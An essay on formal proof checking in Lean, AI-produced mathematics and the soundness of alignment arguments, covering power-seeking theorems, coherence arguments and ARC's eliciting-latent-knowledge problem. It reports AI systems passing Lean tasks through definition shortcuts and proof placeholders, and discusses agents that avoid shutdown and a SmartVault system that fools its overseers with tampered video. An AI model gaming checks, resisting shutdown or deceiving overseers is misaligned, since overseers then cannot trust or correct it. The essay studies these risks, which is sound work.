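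Since then it has become possible to give a computer the detailed version.

### What Lean certifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs, and Lean is the one that mathematicians now discuss most. The user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. Here is the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∃ a : ℤ, m = 2 * a)
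    (hn : ∃ b : ℤ, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : ℤ, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb]; ring⟩
```

The first four lines state the theorem, where ∃ means "there is" and ℤ stands for the integers. The last three are instructions for building the proof, and the word "ring" makes Lean do the algebra that took several lines in the twenty-one-line version. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean expands such instructions into one complete proof, which a part of the program called the kernel then checks. People have to trust the kernel, which its developers keep small so that others can inspect it.

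If the kernel accepts the proof, it is practically certain that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. A reader can repeat the check on her own computer, whereas with the fifty random numbers she would have to take somebody's word. But running the program can convince her even if she hasn't followed a single step of the proof.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the author had carelessly allowed a, b and c to be fractions. Every integer is twice some fraction, so every integer would count as "even", and Lean would still accept the theorem.

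AI systems that write Lean proofs can also exploit such slips. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a project in which AI systems completed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition rather than giving a real proof. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof.

The placeholder has legitimate uses. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the text of a lecture, describes how one can state the Riemann hypothesis, leave its proof blank, and formally check everything that would follow from it. Similarly, for the paper on Ramanujan's function, an AI system called AxiomProver wrote Lean proofs of the paper's results with the abc conjecture as an assumption. Mathematicians who disagree about Mochizuki's claimed proof of abc can therefore still agree that the results follow from the conjecture.

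People also have to work out what a checked proof means. AxiomProver produced the proof behind *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) as well, but the mathematicians had to write the paper themselves. They report that this involved much more than reformatting, because a Lean file is code written for a checker. A human author can condense it by relying on standard arguments and on history that readers share. The doctoral student Adam had to learn the same skill when he cut excess material from his first draft.

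Contributors to mathlib, Lean's main library, review each other's proofs before adding them, and they have conventions for how to write them. Lean's kernel has already ruled out logical errors, so they are applying standards of taste and usefulness, like those for a good definition.

### When the checked proof and the written proof differ

Number theorists had studied and understood Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades before it was formally checked. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the AI system Claude finished formalizing the proof, which dates from the 1990s, in eleven days, producing about fourteen million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read those lines to understand the theorem, because readable accounts already exist.

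The order was different for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a famous problem about them, and published a paper together with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and concluded that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper's proof is correct. The Lean code often places stronger conditions on how fast certain functions may change than the paper does, for example in an estimate called Lemma 8.6. Checking the Lean version of such a lemma does not verify the paper's version, which assumes less.

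Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, doubts that this is fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that he thinks the Lean code solves the problem but the paper describes something different. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two separate proofs. If so, Lean has checked only the proof that is very hard to read, not the more readable one.

Mathematicians can reasonably believe the theorem because of the Lean code, if somebody has confirmed that its statement is the right one. But they can't yet trust the ideas in the paper, which they would need for further work. Although De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong if they thought that nobody would trust a proof without reading it, they were right that reading a proof also enables people to simplify it, teach it and adapt it to other problems.

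### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, in a post titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

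OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. One wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs, and argues that critics would have found many more errors by now if the checking had been poor. This is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, but it was weak so soon after the release because hardly anybody had had time to use the results.

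Mathematicians' first verdicts depended on which quality they were judging. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get an instant Fields Medal. He was judging the result's importance, which is also what mathematicians judge when they give a journal a quick opinion.

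Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he also expected errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones, and worried most about the results without a Lean proof. Being right or fixable is close to D'Alessandro's idea of corrigibility, which also requires a clear outline.

In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and told her that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had sent him some of the texts, he would probably have deleted them. Mathematicians read them because they came from OpenAI, much as they read Mochizuki's preprints because of his reputation. Others were more positive.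 Hector Pasten, who works in Chile, found that the manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked through thirty manuscripts in his own area. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean check. He expects acceptance to take time. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) reports a general reason for such delays that Terence Tao gave earlier in the year. He thinks proofs are becoming abundant, and that mathematicians will increasingly struggle to check them, explain them and absorb them into the subject.

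These manuscripts will be harder to referee than an ordinary submission. Wiles could answer his referees' questions, but the manuscripts have no human author who knows the arguments that well, and outsiders can't question the model. When OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs in August, it credited the arguments to the model and took responsibility for their correctness. It could not take that responsibility for every October manuscript, because it had warned that some might be wrong.

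Mathematicians have begun to write down what they expect of AI-generated results. The Leiden Declaration, which the London Mathematical Society describes in *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, raises concerns about the reliability of automatically generated results and who should get credit for them. On 29 September, an independent advisory group that OpenAI had helped set up recommended that AI companies publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and not turn mathematics into marketing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI followed some of this advice but did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem.

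Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. This would help readers judge the unchecked proofs. If the model often claims success on problems it hasn't solved, its other claims deserve more suspicion, and readers can't tell how often that happens from a list of successes alone.

These expectations did not prevent more secrecy. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had solved part of another famous problem, which is to prove that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be sure that the proof is correct before releasing it, and until then no one else outside OpenAI can check it for gaps.

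## Alignment arguments built around a theorem

When Lean accepts a proof, a reader knows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Mathematicians rarely need more than that, because the objects in their theorems are whatever the definitions make them. Alignment researchers want to learn about actual AI systems, so a theorem helps them only if those systems resemble what its definitions describe. The claim that they do is a modelling assumption, which no proof can establish.

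Two long disputes about alignment each center on a theorem. One is about whether capable AI systems would seek power, and the other is about whether they would act as if maximizing some quantity. In both, people use the theorem in an informal alignment argument, meaning an argument about how AI systems will behave whose main steps nobody has fully proved or measured. Critics mostly accept the theorems and dispute the other steps.

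### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some things, such as money and not being switched off, are useful for nearly any goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Skeptics answered that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to show that the tendency can arise from the structure of a situation, without any human instincts.

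They work with finite Markov decision processes. In each state, an agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters.

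Suppose an agent chooses between two branches. The first leads to end state A, and the second leads to a fork where the agent can choose end state B, C or D. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches. We don't know the end states' rewards, but we assume they are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should go to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, so the probability that the best policy takes the second branch is 3/4. If the second branch had 99 end states, the probability would be 99/100.

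Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward that the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the quantity bounded as γ approaches 1.

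If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the fork is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. It equals the probability above only by coincidence. With exponentially distributed rewards of mean 1, the two powers would be 1 and 11/6, but the best policy would still take the second branch with probability 3/4.

Designers don't draw rewards at random, so the main theorems don't assume that they do. Suppose the rewards at A, B, C and D are 10, 5, 2 and 1, so the first branch is better. There are 24 ways to rearrange these numbers among the four end states. The 10 is at A in only 6 of them, so the second branch is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues say that optimal policies "tend to" do something when it is optimal for most such rearrangements, whichever reward function one starts with.

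The idea of the proof is to exchange the rewards of A and B in any arrangement that makes A strictly best, which makes B strictly best. Different arrangements stay different after the exchange, so at least as many favor the second branch as favor the first. The exchange works because of the theorem's central hypothesis, that the second branch contains a copy of the first. This means that relabeling A as B turns the agent's options in the first branch into some of its options in the second. Irregular randomness in the environment can make this hypothesis fail, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

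The theorem predicts the first move only if the two sides are also separate. If the agent could walk back from A to the start, taking the first branch would no longer rule anything out, and the theorem would concern only where the agent ends up.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game goes to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Avoiding death is therefore best on average for most reward functions, though few of those functions resemble the game's actual score. Designers often model switching an agent off as a single end state too, and Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such situations optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

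More power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal twice as often, so seeking power can be a detour. The title is thus a little broader than the paper's theorems, which connect power with optimal behavior only under certain conditions.

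### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues state that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, but they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. Applying the theorems to a real system requires accepting four substitutions.

| Ordinary words | What stands for them in the theorems |
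|---|---|
| a highly intelligent agent | an optimal policy |
| power | average ability to earn reward |
| being shut down | an end state that leads nowhere else |
| tends to | is optimal for most rearrangements of the rewards |

Turner and colleagues themselves raise a difficulty with the first two. Under some policy, you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second definition in an appendix, which measures power by the best policy the agent knows about.

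The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the other substitutions at length in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He first points out that the argument for catastrophe needs many AI systems to pursue power so far that they would permanently disempower humanity. No theorem here has that conclusion, and showing that power would help with many goals isn't enough to establish it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

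He adds that "power" in the theorems need not involve power over anybody. An agent that values being shut down most gains power, in this sense, by shutting itself down. Turner and colleagues' formula likewise gives the shutdown state the most power if all the reward is there.

Thorstad's best example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, called Dreamland, that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If a ten-state Dreamland replaces A in the small case above, and the agent can stay in whichever state it likes best, there are thirteen places to end up, and the best policy chooses Dreamland with probability 10/13. The same reasoning that implied the agent would avoid A now implies that it tends to shut itself down.

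A defender could accept this, but then designers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this answer, and I see no good way around it either, but it abandons the argument from counting states. If ten similar states should count as one, we can't use the number of states to estimate how likely shutdown is until we know what the agent cares about.

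Thorstad makes a related point about an earlier theorem, from 2015, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. They divide the world into regions and show that an agent will strip resources from regions it cares little about whenever it can use them better elsewhere. Thorstad replies that he treats coffee beans in much the same way. The result is frightening only if the agent gives a low weight to the region where people live, and he thinks designers could easily make that weight high. This reply is too quick, because designers can choose a weight in a model but can't directly set a trained system's values. Much of the disagreement among alignment researchers is about whether training can produce the right ones.

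### Do most rewards mean most systems?

The last substitution has caused the most trouble. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Under most rearrangements of his values, he would commit a crime. But it doesn't follow that he is helpful only by luck, or that he'd be more dangerous if there were more crimes to choose from.

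This shows that counting rearrangements isn't enough. It doesn't show that AI systems are safe, because Thorstad's values come from a human upbringing, while a system's come from a training process that may shape them less reliably. He argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down. That may be true, but a system could understand that something is wrong without being moved by it, a distinction Thorstad made in 2024.

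Two follow-up papers tried to bring the theorems closer to training. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality and studied decision-makers that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. They speculated that the reward function is such a parameter for trained agents, because different rewards would train in different goals. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that training leaves an agent with one of the goals compatible with the rewards it received, and showed that under simplifying assumptions the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers the complaint that the theorems ignore training, but it adds an assumption about which of the compatible goals an agent is likely to learn.

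Turner has since become one of the sharpest critics of this use of his work. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he had already softened an early claim because one relationship he had proved was "a bit tautological", since both sides depended on the same variable. He later accepted another researcher's criticism that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He still thinks the theorems may be informative about agents that plan with goals of their own.

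In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) criticizes arguments for existential risk from AI, including his own work. He says he wrote two papers of irrelevant counting arguments, and he regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems. He argues that reinforcement learning uses reward to control how strongly each experience changes the network, which doesn't imply that the network will want reward.

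His example of a bad count is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that answer those 992 correctly get most of the others wrong, so someone counting functions would predict that the network would memorize its examples without learning to add. That prediction is wrong because training favors some functions enormously over others, and the count treats them all alike.

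The example refutes an inference from "most functions" to "most trained networks". It isn't evidence that training favors safe behavior, and Turner doesn't claim a positive argument that alignment is easy. His memo mainly addresses the idea that a language model might become a schemer even though nobody trained it to pursue goals. He explicitly leaves out systems deliberately trained to act autonomously, and he worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects.

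Another result suggests how little one can prove without such details. Thorstad reports that Dmitri Gallow, who assumed little about what an agent desires, found that agents would generally favor only keeping options open, preserving their current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

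### Must a sensible agent maximize expected utility?

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent that maximizes reward. The other dispute is about an argument for expecting capable AI systems to maximize something. According to this argument, an agent that doesn't will make choices that others can exploit, and a capable agent would avoid that. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a claim of this kind in "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities", which LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* lists alongside several rebuttals.

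The standard illustration is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for anything it prefers. It starts with A, then pays a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and has lost three cents.

People often support the general claim with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, such as a 30 percent chance of A and a 70 percent chance of B, and has four axioms:

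- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- **Continuity.** If L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

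If all four hold, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose the best outcome, A, has utility 1 and the worst, C, has utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C, B has utility 0.6.

This last step uses completeness. Without it, an agent might prefer B to a 40 percent chance of A, prefer a 70 percent chance of A to B, and have no view about the chances in between. Then no single number describes its attitude to B.

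Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose someone can't decide between a job in Oslo and a job in Lima. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar a year in Oslo would make her choose Oslo. For most people it wouldn't, which suggests that they have no preference between the jobs.

Nobody in this dispute denies that the theorem is correct, but it isn't about exploitation. To conclude that unexploitable agents maximize expected utility, one has to show, for each axiom, that violating it makes an agent exploitable. The money pump shows this for cyclic preferences, at least if the agent keeps trading without looking ahead. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has a coherence theorem, by which he means a theorem showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (ones that are worse than some other available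 strategy) unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

The argument has a problem with completeness. Suppose the undecided person has the Oslo job with the extra dollar. She doesn't prefer it to Lima, so she might swap. She doesn't prefer Lima to the original Oslo job either, so she might swap again and end up a dollar worse off. She can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule she may move to Lima, but she won't then accept Oslo without the dollar. Her preferences are still incomplete, but she no longer loses money through this sequence of trades.

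### Replies to Thornley

Some replies dispute what counts as a coherence theorem. One critic said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously one, since it shows that agents with four intuitive properties act as if they were maximizing utility. Thornley answered that he had defined the term in his second sentence. Another critic preferred a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem derives some form of consistency from some sense of avoiding self-defeating behavior. Such theorems exist, but an argument that AI will maximize expected utility still needs the particular one that Thornley says is missing.

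A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* made the better point that Thornley would have to argue harder against completeness and against other ways of showing that agents who violate it are exploitable. Some defenders think the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the wrong one to discuss, and point to Leonard Savage's theorem or to the complete class theorem in statistics. But Savage also assumes completeness, and the complete class theorem assumes a numerical measure of loss, which is much of what needed to be derived.

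The reply I find strongest treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that acts only when every member agrees. Suppose it has two members, and a coin flip decides which of two offers arrives. If the coin lands heads, accepting the offer would mean the first member gains 3 units of utility and the second loses 1. If it lands tails, the second would gain 3 and the first would lose 1. The committee rejects either offer because one member would lose. But if the members had agreed in advance to accept whichever offer came, each would have expected to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1. By its members' own standards, the committee's policy is therefore dominated.

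An agent that maximized the sum of the two utilities would have accepted both offers. More generally, if there are finitely many policies and the agent can randomize among them, every undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. So a theorem leads from avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing something, and it still applies to an agent that follows the rule about options already turned down.

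Still, the theorem assumes that each member already has a utility function and that the agent chooses a whole policy in advance, knowing how likely each offer is. It also does not determine the weights. An agent with incomplete preferences could pick one undominated policy arbitrarily, with no preference between it and the others, and its behavior would still fit a weighted sum.

Whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be useful matters for alignment. Thornley, who posts on LessWrong as EJT, suggests that an agent may have incomplete preferences if it compares plans only after they have passed a validation check. If a useful agent could also lack any preference between running and being shut down, it would have less reason to resist shutdown. The completeness axiom rules out such an agent by assumption.

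### Utility over what?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah had raised a different objection in 2018. Even if we know that an agent maximizes expected utility, we may be able to infer almost nothing about what it does. If outcomes can be whole histories of the world, any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches all day maximizes expected utility if the exact history in which it twitches that way has utility 1 and every other history has utility 0, but nobody would call the robot goal-directed.

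One can avoid this by fixing in advance what counts as an outcome. If an agent cares only about how much money it has at the end, paying three cents to get back to the same position is a real failure. Defenders of coherence arguments say they have this sort of case in mind. But the restriction to money, or to some other set of outcomes, doesn't come from the theorem, so somebody has to argue that it describes the AI system in question.

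AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* also lists a reply by Katja Grace, "Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior". The claim in her title is weaker and more plausible, because an agent that notices it is losing by its own standards has a reason to change. The strength of this force is an empirical question. People can become more capable without becoming more consistent, for example when they learn to solve a textbook's problems without connecting the methods to anything else they know.

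Shah's objection also makes it hard to join the two theorems into one argument that a capable AI must have a utility function and that most utility functions favor power. The first claim is safest when utility can attach to whole histories, while the power-seeking theorems use rewards that attach to single states and add up over time. Turner noticed this difference and agreed that random utilities over whole histories might not produce the same tendencies. He later wrote about when most preference orderings that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do produce them. An argument that combines the theorems needs such a result, because otherwise it uses "utility" in two senses.

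Thorstad cites Adam Bales's 2025 paper "Will AI avoid exploitation?" for doubts about whether advanced AI systems are well modeled as maximizing expected utility.

### Which objections a referee would catch

The objections are of different kinds, and a mathematics referee would be much better placed to catch some than others.

| Objection | Kind | Would a mathematics referee normally catch it? |
|---|---|---|
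| Both sides of an early power-seeking result depended on the same variable | close to an error | yes |
| Randomness, or a way back, can break the symmetry | hypothesis | partly: whether the paper states it, not whether real systems satisfy it |
| Trained systems are rarely optimal | hypothesis | no |
| Shutdown may not resemble a single state | modelling assumption | no |
| Most rearrangements of reward need not mean most trained systems | modelling assumption | no |
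| "Power" need not mean power over people | modelling assumption | no |
| Completeness does not follow from avoiding exploitation | hypothesis | yes, if a paper claimed that it did |
| Utility may attach to whole histories | modelling assumption | rarely |

Only the first is close to a mathematical mistake, and even there Turner's result was true but weaker than he had thought. A referee could find this by asking what each side of the equation depends on, much as the logic student's supervisor asked where n had gone.

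A referee could also make Thornley's complaint, though it isn't about a proof. If an author writes that unexploitable agents maximize expected utility and cites von Neumann and Morgenstern, anyone who looks up the theorem will find that it assumes completeness. This is an inferential gap in Fallis's sense, because the steps the author has in mind don't amount to a proof. Referees can miss such gaps when everyone in a field has cited a result in the same way for years.

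The modelling assumptions are harder to check. A referee at a mathematics journal checks whether the theorem about end states follows from its hypotheses, and may ask whether anybody would care about it, but has no special knowledge of whether switching off a data center resembles entering an end state. Lean wouldn't help, since it would accept the theorem with or without Dreamland. A referee who knows machine learning might raise the question, but could not settle it by reading the proof more carefully. To find out whether "most rearrangements" predicts anything about training, somebody would have to train many systems with different rewards and count how many avoid being shut down.

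## Alignment arguments without a central theorem

Most alignment arguments contain no theorem. Someone describes a way to train an AI system and explains why the system should then behave well, and readers have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Mathematicians have standards for judging arguments, but each standard works because of some fact about mathematics that may not hold for alignment.

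### A builder and a breaker

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that controls the machinery of a building, the SmartVault, to protect a diamond. For each plan it considers, the system predicts what a camera will show, and people judge the predicted video. The system then carries out a plan whose video looked good to them. Some plans produce a video that looks good by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. A system that correctly predicts such a video must in some sense know about the trick, but the people watching don't. The problem is how to train the system to tell them.

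In their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues search for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method. A breaker describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a system that gives a clearly wrong answer to a question it understands, despite knowing better. The builder can ask for more details, and can try to show that the situation contradicts itself or that the method would work in it. If the builder can't show either, they must propose a new method.

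Suppose the builder adds a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions about what the rest of the network has worked out. People train it on situations so simple that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. The breaker points out that training could produce either a direct translator, which puts what the system has worked out about the diamond in human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

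| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | a diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A robber takes it in full view | an empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A robber takes it and leaves a perfect fake | a diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The training data include only situations like those in the top two rows, because people can't reliably label situations like the one in the last row. Both reporters get full marks, so the data don't favor the honest one. If people label a few examples wrongly, the data favor the simulator, which copies their mistakes. The builder had in effect argued that a reporter which answers all the training questions correctly will be honest. That argument would also show that the simulator is honest, so it fails, just as a proof that √2 is irrational fails if it would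 also work for √4.

The builder can revise the method by having a trusted person who knows the truth write the labels. This person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and records what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer thinks of three others, checks for those, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives a wrong answer, and training penalizes it.

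The breaker responds with a better simulator, which checks for all one hundred weaknesses. It answers as well as the translator about any trick a person could devise, so the two reporters again get the same marks. But the simulator will miss an attack that uses a fact about transistors that no human knows.

Next, the builder proposes AI assistants that teach the operator such facts. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are safe and honest. The breaker answers that acquiring knowledge by training a network on data may take less computing power than anything resembling science. For example, it could take much more computing power to train a system that explains why a protein folds as it does than one that only predicts its shape. If the assistants need far more computing power than the SmartVault's own system, people will be tempted to do without them.

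Later proposals penalize features the simulator is expected to have, such as doing a lot of computation to answer a simple question. Christiano and colleagues also find counterexamples to these proposals, but think the counterexample to penalizing computation leaves much more hope than the earlier counterexamples. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the report's main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

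The breaker's stories can fail too. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) tells a story in which an AI system predicts videos by simulating the world atom by atom. He then noticed that this is impossible when the system's own computer is part of the world it must simulate. A weaker version of the story still works, in which the system reasons more roughly but still uses concepts unfamiliar to people.

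This resembles how Lakatos's students used a counterexample to find the step that fails. But the students could count the edges of an actual picture frame, while the breaker describes something that training might produce, without claiming it would. The burden of proof is on the builder, as it is on an author when a referee can't follow a step.

### Objections to judging by the worst case

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, because any training method would surely fail under some conditions. He put the chance of finding a method that appears to work at 25 to 50 percent, based largely on what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He also argued that in theoretical computer science people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. A simple case in which every method fails would therefore be a useful result.

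Others object that the stories are unrealistic. In the SmartVault story, both the system and the people reason with Bayes nets (diagrams of variables linked by probabilities), but real neural networks are much messier. Christiano and colleagues answer that a good method shouldn't fail just because the system reasons simply. Christiano adds that he has seen no alignment method that works only because a network is messy.

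That is a reasonable answer about Bayes nets, but it doesn't cover methods that depend on what training tends to favor. In Turner's example of the network that learned to add, a breaker could have objected that a network which memorized its training problems would also get full marks. Judging by the worst case would then have ruled out a method that worked.

Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because they want a method that works however AI develops. They worry that a method that works for human-level systems could fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to find another. This is a good reason for some people to study the worst case, but it gives no reason to believe that a method that fails this test would fail in practice.

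Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on *My research methodology*. He argued that the breaker could reject any method by saying that nobody can fully control what a network learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. Christiano replied that a story has to explain what the network learned and why that leads to disaster. He keeps adding details until the story either contradicts itself or seems plausible enough, and he agreed that knowing when to stop takes discretion. Shah said he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions about this yet.

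Shah had read the method, three worked examples and Christiano's answers to his questions, and he still couldn't apply the method's central standard himself. That standard, "plausible enough", is tacit, like "enough deductive steps" in Burgess's formula for rigor. Mathematics students learn how many steps are enough by having many sketches corrected. Few people have had that much practice judging failure stories with someone who already does it well.

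### Whether the mathematical standards still work

Mathematicians can safely leave out a step if every expert would supply the same one. Any algebraist who reads "since G has order p, it is cyclic" supplies the same theorem. Christiano and colleagues rely on a similar idea. They compare their vague steps to those of a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because she expects she could formalize it. If they tried to make a counterexample precise and couldn't, they would take that as a warning.

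Alignment researchers can't specify their examples as fully as mathematicians can. Christiano points out that a computer scientist who worries about a graph of two dense clusters joined by two links can list every point and link if necessary. Nobody can completely specify a story about the world. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole graph either.

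Experts also don't always fill in an unstated step the same way. Christiano originally wrote that it would be an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" for an AI system to deceive people and resist correction. One commenter called this bizarre, because they both agreed that a system optimizing for almost anything would do so by default. Christiano meant that the failure would be strange because good software should prevent it, even if it happened by default. In the same sense, it would be strange if unzipping a file made a computer record everything its owner typed, even if this happened to everyone who took no precautions.

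A third person compared AI systems to bridges, pointing out that the bridges people build stay up even though most possible designs would collapse. Someone answered that nobody can yet sketch an AI system that wouldn't collapse. All of them knew the subject, but they had supplied different reasons for the same short phrase. Christiano rewrote the sentence. Until a field has more common background, authors need to write out steps they would rather skip.

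To make a plausibility check, such as the supervisor's doubt about the logic student's theorem, a reader must know what a method can usually prove. Alignment researchers have no collection of methods known to make superhuman systems honest, so they can't tell when a new claim is too strong for its method. They can still ask what else an argument would prove, which requires no experience of earlier successes and is enough to expose the fault in the builder's first proposal.

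Referees trust an author whose earlier theorems have held up. An alignment researcher whose main claims concern systems that don't exist yet can't have a comparable record. The three authors made some forecasts that others could check sooner, such as Christiano's 25 percent chance that major progress within a year would change their picture of the problem. Such forecasts can be used to test how well someone judges a field's progress, but not whether they produce sound arguments.

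Reputation may nevertheless count for more in alignment than in mathematics. In Inglis and Mejía-Ramos's experiments, a famous name made heuristic arguments more persuasive, and alignment arguments are closer to those than to the complete proofs. The commenter who objected to Christiano's phrase worried about this, and thought readers would accept a lot from him because of his reassuring, moderate tone.

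Mathematicians find errors in each other's results by using them. Researchers have used the SmartVault report, but mostly by working on the problem it poses. For example, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors only when the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then applied linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading an answer from a network's internal activity. The probes, especially those on the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

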